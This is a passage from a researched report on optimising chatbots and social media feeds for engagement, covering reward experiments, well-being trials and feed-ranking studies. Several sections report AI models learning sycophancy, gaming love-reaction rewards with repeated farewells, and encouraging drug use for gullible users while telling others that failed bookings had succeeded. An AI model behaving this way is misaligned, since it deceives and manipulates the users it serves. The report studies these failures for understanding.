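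The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per version. With so few, the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% could be chance, though the fall to 8.5% is less likely to be. No users chatted with the altered versions. Pang and colleagues caution that a joyful reaction is an imperfect goal for their method, since someone who wants to talk about an injustice or a bad day may need a reply that doesn't cheer them up.

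### Hearts and thumbs-ups

A positive reaction seems a better signal than another message, because people can continue an argument they hate but seldom give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta tested this on its general chatbot, Meta AI. It trained three versions that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted "love" reactions, and each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

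The version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more love reactions than the baseline, and the one with a heavier weight received 28% more. These relative gains are large, but love reactions are rare, and the 28% gain raised the rate from about 1.00 to 1.28 per thousand messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' judgments, scored the moderate version about 4% lower than the baseline and the heavier one about 16% lower.

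The team noticed that the model had become more cheerful and had started ending conversations. Users often give a heart to a pleasant farewell, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the heavily weighted version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. This version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who had typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

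Farewells can account for only a little of the 28% gain. If the extra farewells also earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. Filtering out "bye" would therefore remove the most obvious effect of the training but leave most of the changes it made.

Chai's reward model pushed chatbots to prolong the conversation, while Meta's pushed them to close it. Neither signal shows when the user would be better off stopping. In one of Meta's examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on their mind, while the reply with the higher predicted love score drops the question and offers a list of resources. Some people would be glad of the list, but others would want to talk.

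The team had reasons to choose love reactions. New users who gave them to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. Predicted and actual love rates also had a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier model versions. But developers hadn't optimised those versions for love reactions, so the team couldn't have predicted from the correlation that a later model would learn to say goodbye. The reward model was also poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users rarely gave them love reactions.

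OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, on a far larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

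Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

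Thumbs-up data were used in both the training and the A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that counts approval, so the A/B tests couldn't serve as an independent check. The testers' impressions could provide one, although they came from a handful of people and weren't quantified. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

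The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up training than Meta's experiment. OpenAI made several changes at once, including fresher training data and a change in how the model used its memory of past chats, and it published no results for the thumbs-up reward alone. It describes the reward only as a likely contributor. Meta changed a single weight, so the cause of the extra farewells is much clearer, though their consequences were milder.

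### Models that mislead only some users

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because an experiment that might teach a chatbot to encourage drug use could not ethically involve real ones. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. The researchers then retrained the Llama model on that feedback, repeating the process over several rounds.

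In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as start using a drug again. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned more positive feedback than treating everyone the same way could.

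Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations contain a harmful reply, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of missing them all. An A/B test would mislead, because the affected users give good ratings. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the model trained with 2% of such users from the original model either.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of it, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in ordinary safety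 data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify and exploit such users if they exist and their messages reveal them. It doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because the researchers wrote that tendency into the simulation. They argue that a very small number would be enough. For a rough sense of scale, Meta's love-reaction data contained 100,000 messages with a heart, so a group making up 2% of users would have supplied about 2,000 if its members reacted as often as everyone else. Few of those would have concerned anything dangerous. It is uncertain whether they would be enough to teach a model to exploit such users, and this probably depends on how strongly the other rewards discourage it.

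### Trials that measured well-being

Researchers outside the companies have measured how chatbots affect users, but none of their trials compares a model before and after engagement training. The closest is an experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They took a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, like the one behind Meta's characters, and adjusted its internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". They tested five settings from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. At +1 the model joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user, and at −1 it was formal and distant.

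The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the settings and to either personal or political topics. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated the model after each conversation and completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being at the start and end of the study.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
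|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Warmth made the model more appealing and made people want more of it, but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. The 95% confidence intervals, shown in brackets, are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small effect of warmth over the month. Mood was better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this benefit faded over the weeks.

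The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only four points. If the gap shrank steadily, it averaged about ten points in the first week, compared with 7.4 over the month. A seven-day A/B test like Meta's would therefore have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth. But people became sadder about conversations ending, and more so with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" a thing more while "liking" it less, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence.

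They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but some individual ratings will drift in those directions by chance, so the figure doesn't estimate how many people became dependent. The comparison between groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

Appeal, attachment and the wish for more AI companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. A developer who tuned warmth for engagement would probably stop near the setting that also produced the strongest attachment. The researchers place the median model released in 2025 at about +0.28.

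The trial is limited as evidence about products because participants talked to an assigned model on a schedule, while users of companion apps choose their character and can talk for hours. Both groups used a chatbot, so the results show that warmth had no measurable benefit for well-being, but they don't show that chatting itself had no effect. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A separate group who had chatted only once did about as well as the people who had a month of personal conversations, so Kirk and colleagues suspect the difference reflects a missed benefit more than direct harm.

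Smaller trials also give reasons not to assume that companion chatbots cure loneliness or are unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a preregistered experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a larger four-week trial with 981 people. It measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately from loneliness, which is useful because someone can come to depend on a chatbot without feeling lonelier.

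Their participants sent just over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day, so even this trial mostly tested light use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on people who chose a companion app and kept using it. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular app for talking to fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the app most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being.

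The association is small. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation heavier would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being together. Losing touch with friends may lead someone to use a chatbot, and the chatbot may even help. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start, but that can't account for a friendship that ended during the year.

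The newest trial used random assignment, which can separate these explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time interacting with others. Most of them had been using ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that asking an AI for help can replace asking a person. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers, although the control group's day without AI was meant to reduce this effect. If the explanation is right, a chatbot can reduce its users' human contact even if it doesn't flatter them, prolong the conversation or pretend to be their friend.

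## Studies of ranked feeds: what engagement selects and how users rate it

Platforms ranked posts by engagement for years before they trained text generators on it. Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016. Before that, users saw the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Researchers have since compared the two kinds of feed, and a few have asked users whether they wanted the posts the algorithm picked. The companies that tested notifications, advertisements and chat characters reported nothing similar.

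Feeds also set the rewards that many generators chase, because a post has to do well with the ranking algorithm to reach many readers.

### The weights at Facebook and X

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations among friends and relatives, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. The point system behind the change became public in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty. Facebook meant the high weights to reward conversation, but an argument in the comments could earn a post as many points as a friendly exchange.

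In a 2019 report, Facebook researchers relayed an estimate from a Polish political party's social media team that it had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. One party's estimate is thin evidence, but the model of Immorlica and colleagues predicts this adjustment.

The *Washington Post* reported a month later that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes starting in 2017. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company lowered the angry emoji's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

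Facebook replied in 2021 that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before the company existed. This fairly answers the charge that Facebook polarised whole countries. It doesn't address the narrower point that Facebook apparently lost no activity when it stopped rewarding posts for angry emoji reactions.

Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a commentary from a New York University research centre, reports that the code counted a like as half a repost, a reply as 27 reposts (or 54 likes), and a reply that the post's author answers as 75 reposts.

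X released new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The release of 13 August added the weights in actual use, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passes on the main ones from a *Business Insider* report:

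| Predicted action | Approximate weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 40 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by private message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reposting | 1 | 2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 1 |

According to *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walk-through of the code by the newsletter codepointer, X's system scores posts and then lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed.

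A reply now counts as much as ten likes in a post's score, down from 54 under the 2023 weights that CSMaP describes. Suppose an author can make a post more provocative, and expects to lose 20 likes for each extra reply. This would have raised the post's score in 2023, but now lowers it. Copying a link now has the heaviest weight, and it takes more intention than a retort. But people also copy links to show friends something appalling, and an author can ask readers to copy the link.

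Hutchinson presents the weights as posting advice, and Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) does the same for musicians, with tips on native video, chains of replies and the penalty for outside links. The Knight First Amendment Institute commentary had described such gaming as a risk of publishing the 2023 code. An author can now give a language model the list of weights and ask for posts to match. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders criticise them, but outsiders still have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to let third parties check this, as TechNews 科技新報 reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source").

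### What 806 Twitter users thought of their feeds

A platform's weights show what it rewards, but not how users rate the result. To find that out, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. All of them said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

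A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements and shuffled the two sets together. For each tweet, they asked about the author's emotions, the person's own emotions, and whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also asked how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made the person feel about each side.

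The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones. "Out-group" means the political side that the person in question opposes.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Author's hostility towards the out-group | +0.24 |
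| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm selected strongly for anger and hardly at all for what people said they wanted. The shift of 0.47 standard deviations in anger would move the middle of a normal distribution to about its 68th percentile, while the shift of 0.06 in stated preference would move it only to the 52nd. Among political tweets, the algorithm did worse than no algorithm at giving people what they said they wanted. Milli and colleagues had preregistered their analysis, and the results were similar when GPT-4's labels replaced the readers' judgements about the tweets.

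Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The algorithm was a success by that measure, but time spent could not show that people wanted its political choices less. This is the welfare gap, with welfare measured by users' own judgement.

Readers wanted the algorithm's political tweets less but its tweets overall slightly more, so they presumably preferred its choices on other subjects, such as sport or jokes. They felt happier as well as angrier when reading its tweets. Engagement may predict fairly well which jokes someone will enjoy but poorly which political arguments they will be glad to have read.

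People may tell researchers they dislike nasty tweets because that is the respectable answer. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it is why economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers. But wanting to look respectable doesn't easily explain why people gave favourable answers about hostile tweets from their own side when the researchers re-ranked the feed.

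The study has other limits. It captured each feed at one moment and treated the first ten tweets as equally important, though a real user skims past most of them and may remember one. Answering the same questions for twenty rounds is tiring, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%).

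Some of the algorithm's long-run effect is also present in the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them and authors learn to write what it promotes. Comparing the two feeds would therefore understate how much the algorithm has changed what people read.

### Which accounts gained reach

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to find out which accounts benefited. To balance the sample politically, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. The chronological feeds contained posts from about 22,900 accounts, and the ranked feeds from about 11,800. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The *New York Times*, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely shown accounts in the chronological feeds,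 but not in the ranked ones.

Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, whichever party the reader supported. The advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and what kind of verification it had. These are correlations, and agitating accounts may differ from calm ones in unmeasured ways. Still, they suggest that Twitter's algorithm rewarded a style of writing more than a political position, and any author or text generator can adopt a style.

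More engagement doesn't always bring a larger boost from the algorithm, however. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, studied tweets from January and February 2023. The algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets without any likes by about 88%. It raised the visibility of tweets with low and middling repost rates by about 75%, but that of tweets near the top of the range by only 34%. So an author gains a lot of visibility by going from no reaction to some, but may get less help from the algorithm in going from popular to extremely popular than the weights suggest.

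### Ranking the same tweets by what users wanted

Milli and colleagues also constructed a hypothetical ranking. They gave each tweet one point if the user wanted to see such tweets, zero if the user was indifferent and minus one if the user did not want to see them. They then selected the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. Tweets in the new feeds expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those chosen by Twitter's ranking. They were also less partisan and contained less hostility between political sides.

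Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. A Democrat, for example, might reject a Republican's insults about Democrats but welcome a Democrat's insults about Republicans. The feeds also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly better than with Twitter's ranking. People's preferences for their own feeds differ here from what would be good for public debate, so measuring those preferences better would not show what is good for public debate.

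A three-point scale produces many ties, and in another version the researchers broke them by preferring the less hostile tweet. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. It also didn't lower users' ratings of the tweets they were shown, because it only chose between tweets they had rated equally.

These results are exploratory. Each user's ratings determined which tweets were selected, and the same user then made most of the judgements used to evaluate them. A user annoyed by a tweet could easily have rated it both angry and unwanted for that reason. The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it came from Twitter's engagement algorithm. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained any. They did not test how time spent on the site would change, which matters to a platform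 that sells advertising.

### Replies to posts that people reject

Engagement and stated preferences differ partly because people argue. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each participant completed a standard questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in various sets of posts, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

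Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The researchers then looked at what people did in the following 24 hours:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
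| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but they were much less selective about this when replying, and Democrats on average replied to posts slightly at odds with their values. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a user argues with an infuriating post, the algorithm counts the reply as a strong sign of interest, and the user gets more posts of the same kind.

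Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, so the explanation depends on their weight. Epstein and colleagues, citing Twitter's 2023 documentation, say a reply was worth up to 27 likes. That is half of CSMaP's figure, perhaps because Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it. If a reply counted as 27 likes and every other action as one, replies would make up about 66% of the total weight. At the August 2026 ratio of ten likes to a reply, they would make up 42%. These figures are rough because the real formula uses predicted probabilities instead of counts, but they show how a rare action can dominate a feed's ranking.

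The loop remains a hypothesis. The study had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the reply figures are based on about 65 of them. A simpler mechanism could also produce much of the mismatch. The algorithm most strongly promoted rule-following, security and tradition, and if it did so for everybody, people who rank those values low would get an unsuitable feed however they behaved. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports Epstein's comment to a reporter that the difference between the parties might come from the amount of right-wing content on X or from Democrats arguing more. A second, preregistered study found a similar gap between the parties, but a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

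A mismatch with someone's values also doesn't prove that the feed serves them badly. A person who cares most about protecting nature may want to read about a plan to drill in a national park, even in a post that praises the plan. Milli and colleagues asked users about the tweets themselves, which comes closer to measuring user welfare.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that X had since changed its algorithm and cut recommendations of rage bait by an order of magnitude, according to *斯坦福大学研究* ("Stanford University study", 2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The lower weight on replies is consistent with his claim but doesn't confirm the size of the cut, and the study's data come from 2024.

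### Impulsive and deliberate choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, offer a more general explanation of why behaviour can mislead an algorithm. People show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should learn more prejudice. In their laboratory experiment, more automatic behaviour led to more biased algorithms.

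The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. The News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose with more care. The News Feed was less likely to show white users posts from their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts from their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the racial difference in the News Feed remained after the researchers accounted for users' stated preferences, and users reported behaving more automatically with posts than with potential friends.

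Friend suggestions differ from posts in many other ways, including how often people see them and what information the algorithm has, so the audit alone can't isolate the effect of haste. The laboratory experiment can, but only in an artificial setting. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that the same kind of algorithm will learn different things from hasty choices than from careful ones.

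Deliberation doesn't remove every bias. In Agan and colleagues' audit, ranking by stated preferences would have shown users more posts from people of other races and religions, but in Milli and colleagues' re-ranking, it showed them fewer posts from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party on reflection as well as by reflex. If so, slowing users down before asking what they want would record their preferences more accurately but wouldn't make their answers any less partisan.

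### Experiments on political attitudes

Researchers have to assign people to different feeds to learn whether a feed changes anyone's mind, because the studies of content can't show this. The results of these experiments look contradictory.

During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes over three months.

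In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) left X's algorithm in place but used a browser extension to move certain political posts up or down in the feed. The extension intercepted each batch of 35 posts before the user saw it. A classifier picked out the political posts, and a language model identified those expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them feel colder by about the same amount. Milli and colleagues note that moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

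*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest independent test of X's feed as the company built it. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Because 76% had used the ranked feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

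Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 40.9% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political views, and neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

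A small sample can't explain the missing effect, because the part of the experiment that tested switching off had about three times as many people as the part that tested switching on. Gauthier and colleagues attribute it to the accounts that people follow. Participants who got the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, so their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who leaves the ranked feed after years of using it still follows such accounts. The researchers caution that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure, such as a wish for control, which could contribute to the asymmetry.

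Guess and colleagues switched an algorithm off for people who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect when they did the same, which accounts for much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. Neither study changed hostility between the parties. Piccardi and colleagues did, probably because they changed the amount of hostile content directly. Swapping a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of these changes may offset each other. For example, X's algorithm in 2023 showed more posts from activists and far fewer from news organisations, but also 21% more entertainment.

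The platforms and the times also differed. In 2020 Facebook's feed came largely from friends and groups, while X in 2023 was more political and had a new owner. YouTube offers another case with small effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes three experiments with slanted or balanced video recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage, and its title states the main finding. Like A/B tests, these experiments don't measure what happens when authors change their writing to suit an algorithm.

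A change in political opinions doesn't show whether users are better off, since people who change their minds may be better or worse informed. Gauthier and colleagues also measured well-being and found no significant effect. Judging by the reported p-value, switching the algorithm on changed well-being by between a loss of 0.10 standard deviations and a gain of 0.04. People used X more but were about as satisfied with their lives as before. Similarly, the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial were more engaging but didn't improve users' emotional health.

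### From choosing posts to writing them

The finding most likely to carry over from feeds to generators is that signals differ in how well they reflect users' values. On X, likes and reposts agreed with people's values, but replies often didn't. Pang and colleagues' tests of chatbot messages also suggested that replies are a poor signal. Agreement across such different settings gives developers some reason to trust replies less than likes as a reward. Likes still aren't a safe reward, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed with thumbs-up ratings, a similar signal.

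The feed's ranking also affects the data that generators are trained on. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm picks posts that people like, but it also affects how many likes a post gets by controlling who sees it. A reward model trained on these counts can't easily separate what readers enjoyed from what the platform promoted. If X's algorithm favoured agitating accounts in 2023, a generator trained on that year's likes would learn to write somewhat agitating posts even if readers were indifferent to agitation.

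The effect sizes don't apply to text generators. The 0.47 standard deviation increase in anger came from selecting among tweets that people had written, mostly for their own reasons. A generator isn't limited to existing tweets, and safety training may restrain it, so only measurements of generated text can show how much anger its posts would express.

In Milli and colleagues' pool, hostility and the other side's opinions often appeared in the same tweet, so a ranking that respected users' wishes had to drop both. A generator, unlike a feed, can state the opinion and leave out the insult. Whether people would then want to read it is an open question, and rewarding a generator for replies would do little to encourage such posts.

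X can lower the weight of a reply and re-rank every feed that day. But a text generator trained in 2023 to provoke replies will keep provoking them until somebody retrains it, even though the platform now gives them much less weight.

The lasting effect that Gauthier and colleagues found came through the accounts people chose to follow. It could well apply to a generator that runs its own account, but not to a tool that rewrites notifications, which has no followers. If the algorithm promotes the generator's account for a few weeks, people who follow it during that time will keep seeing its posts after the promotion ends, even in a chronological feed.

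## Surveys and choice experiments on what users want

To judge whether engagement serves users, researchers need evidence of what users want that doesn't come from clicks. Milli and colleagues asked people to rate individual tweets. Other researchers have asked people what kinds of content should spread, offered them money to quit a platform, let them restrict their own later use, or measured their mood after they stopped using it. These methods can give different answers about the same person, partly because they measure different things.

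| Method | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single posts | Say whether they want more posts like this one | Tiring, so each person rates only a few |
| Opinion surveys | Judge whole categories, such as "divisive content" | People may picture different posts |
| Payment offers | Name the price at which they would quit | The price depends on what their friends do |
| Limits set in advance | Restrict their own later use | Shows how much they want to read, not what |
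| Trials of quitting | Stop for some weeks and report their mood | Depends on what they do instead |

### The case for clicks and the case against

Rathje and Van Bavel acknowledge in *The Psychology of Virality* that many economists consider behaviour more meaningful than survey answers. A survey answer doesn't commit people to anything, so they can describe the reader they would like to be, or the one they think the researcher would respect. A click takes at least a little time, and platforms collect huge numbers of clicks, including from people who would never fill in a questionnaire.

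Stated preferences are also scarce because people seldom bother to state them. In the *Compass* experiment, one participant whose controls were on a page outside the feed forgot that they existed. Participants who could also adjust their preferences inside the feed made 73 of their 92 adjustments there. So even people with clear wishes may not record them unless a platform makes it very easy.

Critics reply that behaviour reflects more than what people want. Rathje and Van Bavel point out that 70% of smokers say they would like to quit, and that people may stare at a car crash without wanting more crashes. In *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, Morewedge (2024) argues that algorithms trained on clicks, views and purchases learn the biases behind those actions.

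Part of this dispute is testable. If people's stated wishes are only talk, they shouldn't give up money or convenience to act on them.

### What people think should go viral

Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, surveyed 511 people matched to the American population by age, gender, and race or ethnicity. For each category of content, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether it goes viral and whether it should. They thought that divisive, negative and false content goes viral but shouldn't, and that accurate, nuanced and educational content should but doesn't. Their answers varied little with their politics or how much they used social media. In *Guilty as Charged*, an Association for Psychological Science podcast interview, Rathje says that Republicans were very slightly less worried about misinformation.

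Some of this agreement probably comes from the wording. Two people who disagree about which posts are misinformation can still agree that misinformation shouldn't spread. Milli and colleagues' participants, who judged actual tweets, were fairly tolerant of attacks on the other political side. The survey also asked what should spread through society, not what people want to read themselves. Someone can enjoy a cruel joke and still prefer that it not reach millions.

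Rathje and Van Bavel call the mismatch between sharing and approval the "paradox of virality". It may be less paradoxical than it sounds, because a few people do much of the sharing. They cite an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation on the platform. Suppose 30 of 1,000 users each share 50 hostile posts a week, and the other 970 each share one post a week, which is hostile one time in ten. About 65% of all shares are then hostile, even though 97% of users mostly share friendly posts and no one has to act against their stated wishes.

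A feed that predicts each user's own behaviour can partly allow for these differences, but a generator trained on total shares can't, because the busiest 30 users contribute most of its data. Better use of behavioural data can help, though. Rathje and Van Bavel describe a study in which hostile tweets got more likes in total but fewer likes per retweet, and human judges also disapproved more of tweets with few likes per retweet.

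To find contradictions between what a person says they want and what they engage with, researchers have to measure both in the same people. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) did this with young adults, who had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and interact with them as they normally would. Participants also divided a fixed number of coins among types of content according to how much of each they wanted to see. The researchers counted a gap when somebody engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none.

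The coins improve on an ordinary survey because wanting more of one thing means accepting less of another. The usual reason for trusting behaviour more than answers is that behaviour has consequences, but reacting to a post in a mock feed has none, so that reason doesn't apply here.

### Recommendations for the reader someone would like to be

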